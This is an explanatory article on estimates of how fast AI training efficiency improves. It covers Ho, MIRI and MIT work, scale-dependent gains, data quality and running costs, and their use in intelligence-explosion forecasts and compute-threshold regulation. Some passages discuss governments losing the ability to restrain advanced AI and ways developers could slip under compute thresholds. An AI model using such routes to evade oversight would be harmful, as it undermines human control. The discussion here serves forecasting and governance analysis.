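Other estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute. The 60× figure is a weighted average across capability levels, and the median is 16× per year.

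| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 5 months |
| MIRI, 2025, overall guess | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3 months |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | All training, including after pretraining | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 4 months |

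The newer figures cover more kinds of improvement, so the rise from 3 to 10 doesn't show that progress has sped up by that much. Ho's best guess is also openly a personal judgement, and Ho joked that it might depend on "what I had for breakfast that morning".

The price of a given level of AI performance, which none of these figures measures, has also fallen quickly, but it reflects cheaper chips, competition between sellers and the cost of running a model after training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the first two effects. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year. This matches the 2024 estimate but only weakly confirms it, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without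 making it cheaper to train.

### Use in forecasts

The clearest use of the 2024 estimate in forecasting is in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software, which makes them better researchers, so progress accelerates even without more chips. Models of the scenario depend on r, the return to research effort. If doubling all the research done so far also doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and slows down if r is below 1.

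Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort, so they need a rate of algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates of r use the threefold yearly gain from the 2024 paper, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have criticised that figure as too low. If, for illustration, cumulative research effort doubles in a year, r is about 1.6 when efficiency triples and about 3.3 when it grows tenfold. Ho's higher estimate therefore makes an explosion look more likely. But if much of the measured gain came from training larger models, as the MIT group's experiments suggest, these calculations overstate the effect of research effort. Weighing both points, Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before. In a joint article of November 2025, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate relies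 on weak evidence and needs experiments.

The rate has an equally large effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when effective compute would reach that level. Its median estimate was 2050. Ho, drawing on an analysis by the blogger Scott Alexander, writes that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra assumed too little algorithmic progress. Users can set the rate themselves in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a later forecast of the same type.

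Other well-known forecasts are connected to the 2024 estimate more loosely, because they use the same concept rather than the number itself. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes Epoch's GATE model as a descendant of Cotra's method that adds the effect of automated AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, assume that training compute stops growing once AI can do all the coding work of the best engineers. They still expect superintelligence about a year later, so the gains would have to come from better software.

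### Use in compute thresholds

Some regulations and proposals apply extra rules to any model whose training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP. They use compute as a proxy for danger because regulators can count it, whereas they can't measure in advance how dangerous a model will be. Better algorithms make compute a less reliable proxy.

If rules apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and a model with some dangerous ability needs exactly that much compute today, a halving time of 8.4 months would let a developer train an equally capable model three years later with about 5×10^24 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the threshold, so the rules would not apply. The threshold still covers the leading developers' newest models, because those developers keep using more physical compute, but it misses a growing number of smaller models with abilities that once seemed to need oversight.

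*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out the obvious remedy, which is to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve, but nobody knows how fast that is. Over three years, the preprint's interval would justify dividing the threshold by anything from 6 to 256, and Ho's current best guess by 1,000. Lowering it also brings more developers under the rules, and there can be good reasons to raise it instead, for example if society has learned to defend itself against a given ability. An automatic schedule tied to one estimate would be a mistake. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out just before the joint estimate, recommends reviewing thresholds at least once a year, which is easier to defend.

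*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites Ho and colleagues and gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute requirements. It concludes that governments will have to lower their thresholds and that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. The low end of the range is the 2024 study's central estimate, so the range excludes slower rates that are also consistent with that study.

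The erosion could also be faster than the 2024 estimate, which covers only pretraining. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a threshold. A developer can let a finished model use more compute for each answer, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of its original training compute.

In the most extreme case in *The Closing Window*, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controls on compute would become unworkable. The 2024 estimate can't support a prediction that this will happen. Ho and colleagues wrote that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether the efficiency gains carry over to small training runs.

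## The MIT group's finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated the halving time from models that other people had built. Their method could show that models had become more efficient, but not which improvements were responsible or whether small training runs had benefited as much as large ones. Thompson's group investigated both questions by training old and new designs itself. Hans Gundlach led the project and Thompson supervised it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows. If so, developers with little compute saw much slower progress than the 2024 estimate implies.

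### Removing innovations one at a time

In the first experiment, they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, before each layer's calculation instead of after it. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters during training gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Other changes gave less than 1.2-fold.

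Forecasters usually assume that such gains multiply. If that were true, the modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured. The four changes that developers made after the first transformers would have produced a combined gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

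They then included generous estimates from other studies for innovations they couldn't easily test: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The combined gain was about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate was 22,000-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### The transformer's growing lead

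The second experiment tested whether the missing gain appears only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They fitted a scaling law to the best results of each:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The exponent α determines how quickly loss falls as compute increases. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's lead widens as both get more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4.

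Most other innovations showed no such pattern. A "retro" transformer, with the four later changes undone, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those changes seem to give roughly the same small gain at every size.

The second scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla law. In 2020, an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on bigger models. The Chinchilla researchers found that developers should increase the amount of training text just as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla law was correct and calculated, without running experiments, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3×10^22 and 46-fold at 10^25. The gain applies only to developers who had followed the older advice, and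 Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many did.

### Rebuilding the total

They combined these results at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | Extrapolated from the experiments |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7-fold | Calculated from the Chinchilla law |
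| Everything else, chiefly mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | First experiment and other studies |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up factors that multiply. The total works out to a 2.1-fold gain a year from 2012 to 2023, or a halving time of about 11 months instead of eight. It still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could account for the rest.

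For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a gain of only about 20-fold over the same period. Moore's law would have given a 32-fold gain in ten years, so hardware may have improved faster than algorithms at that scale.

### Progress compared with what?

If the gain from an algorithm changes with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. A hypothetical developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with the same methods but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Compared with an LSTM, these models seem to become 63 percent more efficient each year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Compared with a dense transformer, which uses its whole network for every word, they are always twice as efficient, so measured progress is zero.

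This matters for the effective compute formula, which multiplies physical compute by a gain that depends only on the date. If a forecaster added the 63 percent to the growth in physical compute and used the result in a scaling law fitted to transformers, they would count the same improvement twice, because that law already includes the transformer's better use of large amounts of compute.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

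The evidence for a widening gap is strong within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, where the fitted curves explain at least 98 percent of the variance. The evidence for the 352-fold figure is much weaker because it extends the curves to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 2024 estimate, so the experiments don't refute it for large training runs. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain throughout the range.

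In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho found the argument plausible but called the extrapolation heroic, because scale dependence might itself change with scale. Ho had spoken to Gundlach and got the impression that the project was short of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips Nvidia introduced in 2017.

The LSTM might also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years working out how to train transformers at different sizes and have published little on doing the same for LSTMs. Better training settings could narrow the gap. A recent study used better settings to nearly close a similar gap for an older training procedure that researchers had long considered inherently worse for transformers.

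Other evidence suggests that scale dependence isn't unique to the LSTM. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that enlarges a model during training. The method is 1.6 times as efficient as ordinary training at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2×10^21, according to the paper's fitted scaling laws. The researchers tested the new method's law on a run eight times larger than any used to fit it, and the prediction held. This is a useful check on this kind of extrapolation, though the MIT group extrapolated much further.

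The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Early readers of the MIT study objected that its twofold estimate of this gain was too low, because these models need more training text than dense ones to perform at their best, and many comparisons don't provide it. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. The studies disagree widely on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. Replacing the twofold estimate with the 7-fold one would raise the MIT group's total to nearly 12,000-fold, which would close most of the gap with the 2024 estimate and strengthen the case for scale dependence.

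*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the opposite view, attributing efficiency gains mostly to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The first MIT experiment is evidence against this for the changes it covered, but it can't rule out many small improvements that companies never published.

A second FutureTech study supports the emphasis on compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes the leading models' advances mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry brought a 7.5-fold gain. Developers also differed by as much as 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. This variation supports Whitfill's objection to the 2024 estimate, which assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms.

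### Data or algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality and left their threefold estimate for it out of the 3,360-fold total. Some researchers think better data was the main source of progress. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), pointing out that developers had moved from raw web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well.

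*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* combines this argument with the MIT result. Its author thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, the post considers nanochat, a small 2026 model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost about 600 times less to train. It roughly divides that saving into factors of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software for the chips. These are guesses by someone who disclaims any expertise in training language models, but they show that the saving can be explained without a steady stream of large algorithmic discoveries.

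According to the post, it was also puzzling that the first version of the MIT study seemed to explain all of the 2024 estimate, because that left no room for innovations the study had omitted, such as those that let models handle long passages of text. The revised total removes the puzzle because it leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the question directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data over the period was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in model recipes was equivalent to a 3.7-fold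 increase.

This conflicts less with the MIT result than it seems to. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study excluded the largest gain in the MIT total. They found a 1.24-fold gain a year from model design, in line with the small improvements the MIT group measured. Including data raised the gain to 1.57-fold a year, still well below the threefold of the 2024 estimate. One explanation they give is that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale.

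Data gains may also depend on scale, but shrink rather than grow as it increases. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful at high enough compute. If that holds generally, the 12-fold figure overstates how much better filtering helped the leading models.

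Neither group measured reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to reason step by step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence doesn't explain that well, and Ho thought better data was a more likely reason.

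### The cost of running a model

The MIT group also produced the estimate of a threefold yearly gain in the cost of running a finished model, in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote during a test by the price at the time. A model that needed long chains of reasoning therefore counted as expensive even if its price per word was low. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year before they allowed for competition and cheaper hardware.

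The threefold figure for algorithmic progress includes everything other than hardware and competition, such as better data. How fast the cost fell depended heavily on the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

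*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the threefold gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too. If this is right, the two MIT findings are consistent, and much of the progress in cheap models comes from the compute that went into expensive ones.

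Forecasters already use the price estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a software intelligence explosion, which depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Tadepalli therefore uses the MIT group's rate as the main input and averages it with three training estimates to get a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return to research effort is 1.07, barely enough for an explosion.

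When Tadepalli's simulations allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. But Tadepalli deliberately left out limits on training compute, the bottleneck that scale-dependent algorithms would create.

### Consequences for forecasts and policy

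Gundlach and colleagues single out two forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains regardless of compute, the AI 2027 scenario and Epoch's GATE model. They expect progress to be more uneven, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. Such changes may also be hard to recognise early, because an algorithm that will be transformative in a huge training run can look mediocre in a small test. A shortage of compute could therefore delay such an algorithm's discovery as well as its use.

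The MIT group also concludes that algorithmic progress has favoured large developers. By its revised figures, efficiency has improved several thousand-fold since 2012 for a company at the 2023 frontier, but only about 20-fold for someone working with 10^16 FLOP. This makes the extreme scenario in *The Closing Window*, a dangerous model trained on one consumer chip, seem less likely. The finding is less reassuring about distilled models, since a small developer can copy abilities that someone else paid to create.

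Whether small developers eventually catch up also depends on how one measures their performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), another FutureTech paper, proves that the gap disappears in the long run on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, but can persist on a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can complete. The paper's model gives large and small developers the same algorithmic gains, which the scale result contradicts. But the proof works for any two rates of exponential growth, so slower gains for small developers would delay the gap's disappearance without preventing it.

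Gundlach and colleagues argue that if most algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Thompson had thought possible in 2020, then shortages of energy or chips, or legal limits on training, could substantially slow algorithmic progress too. This is the finding's most important consequence for governance.

Forethought applies this to two policy proposals. One is a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and ban some algorithmic research, partly because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold each year. If that rate is too high for runs of a fixed size, the cap would stay effective for longer and the research ban would be less necessary. The other, AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make good algorithms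 easier to notice. For example, if the transformer had not yet been invented, even a badly built first version would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that the MIT experiments undermine the standard model, in which better algorithms multiply the value of any amount of compute. They illustrate the alternative with an extreme case:

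capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring no further gains until compute grows, so AI systems that improved only their own software would stall.

But they offer another explanation for the MIT result. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might search for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The MIT experiments can't show how productive that search would be, because they covered only algorithms discovered while compute was growing.
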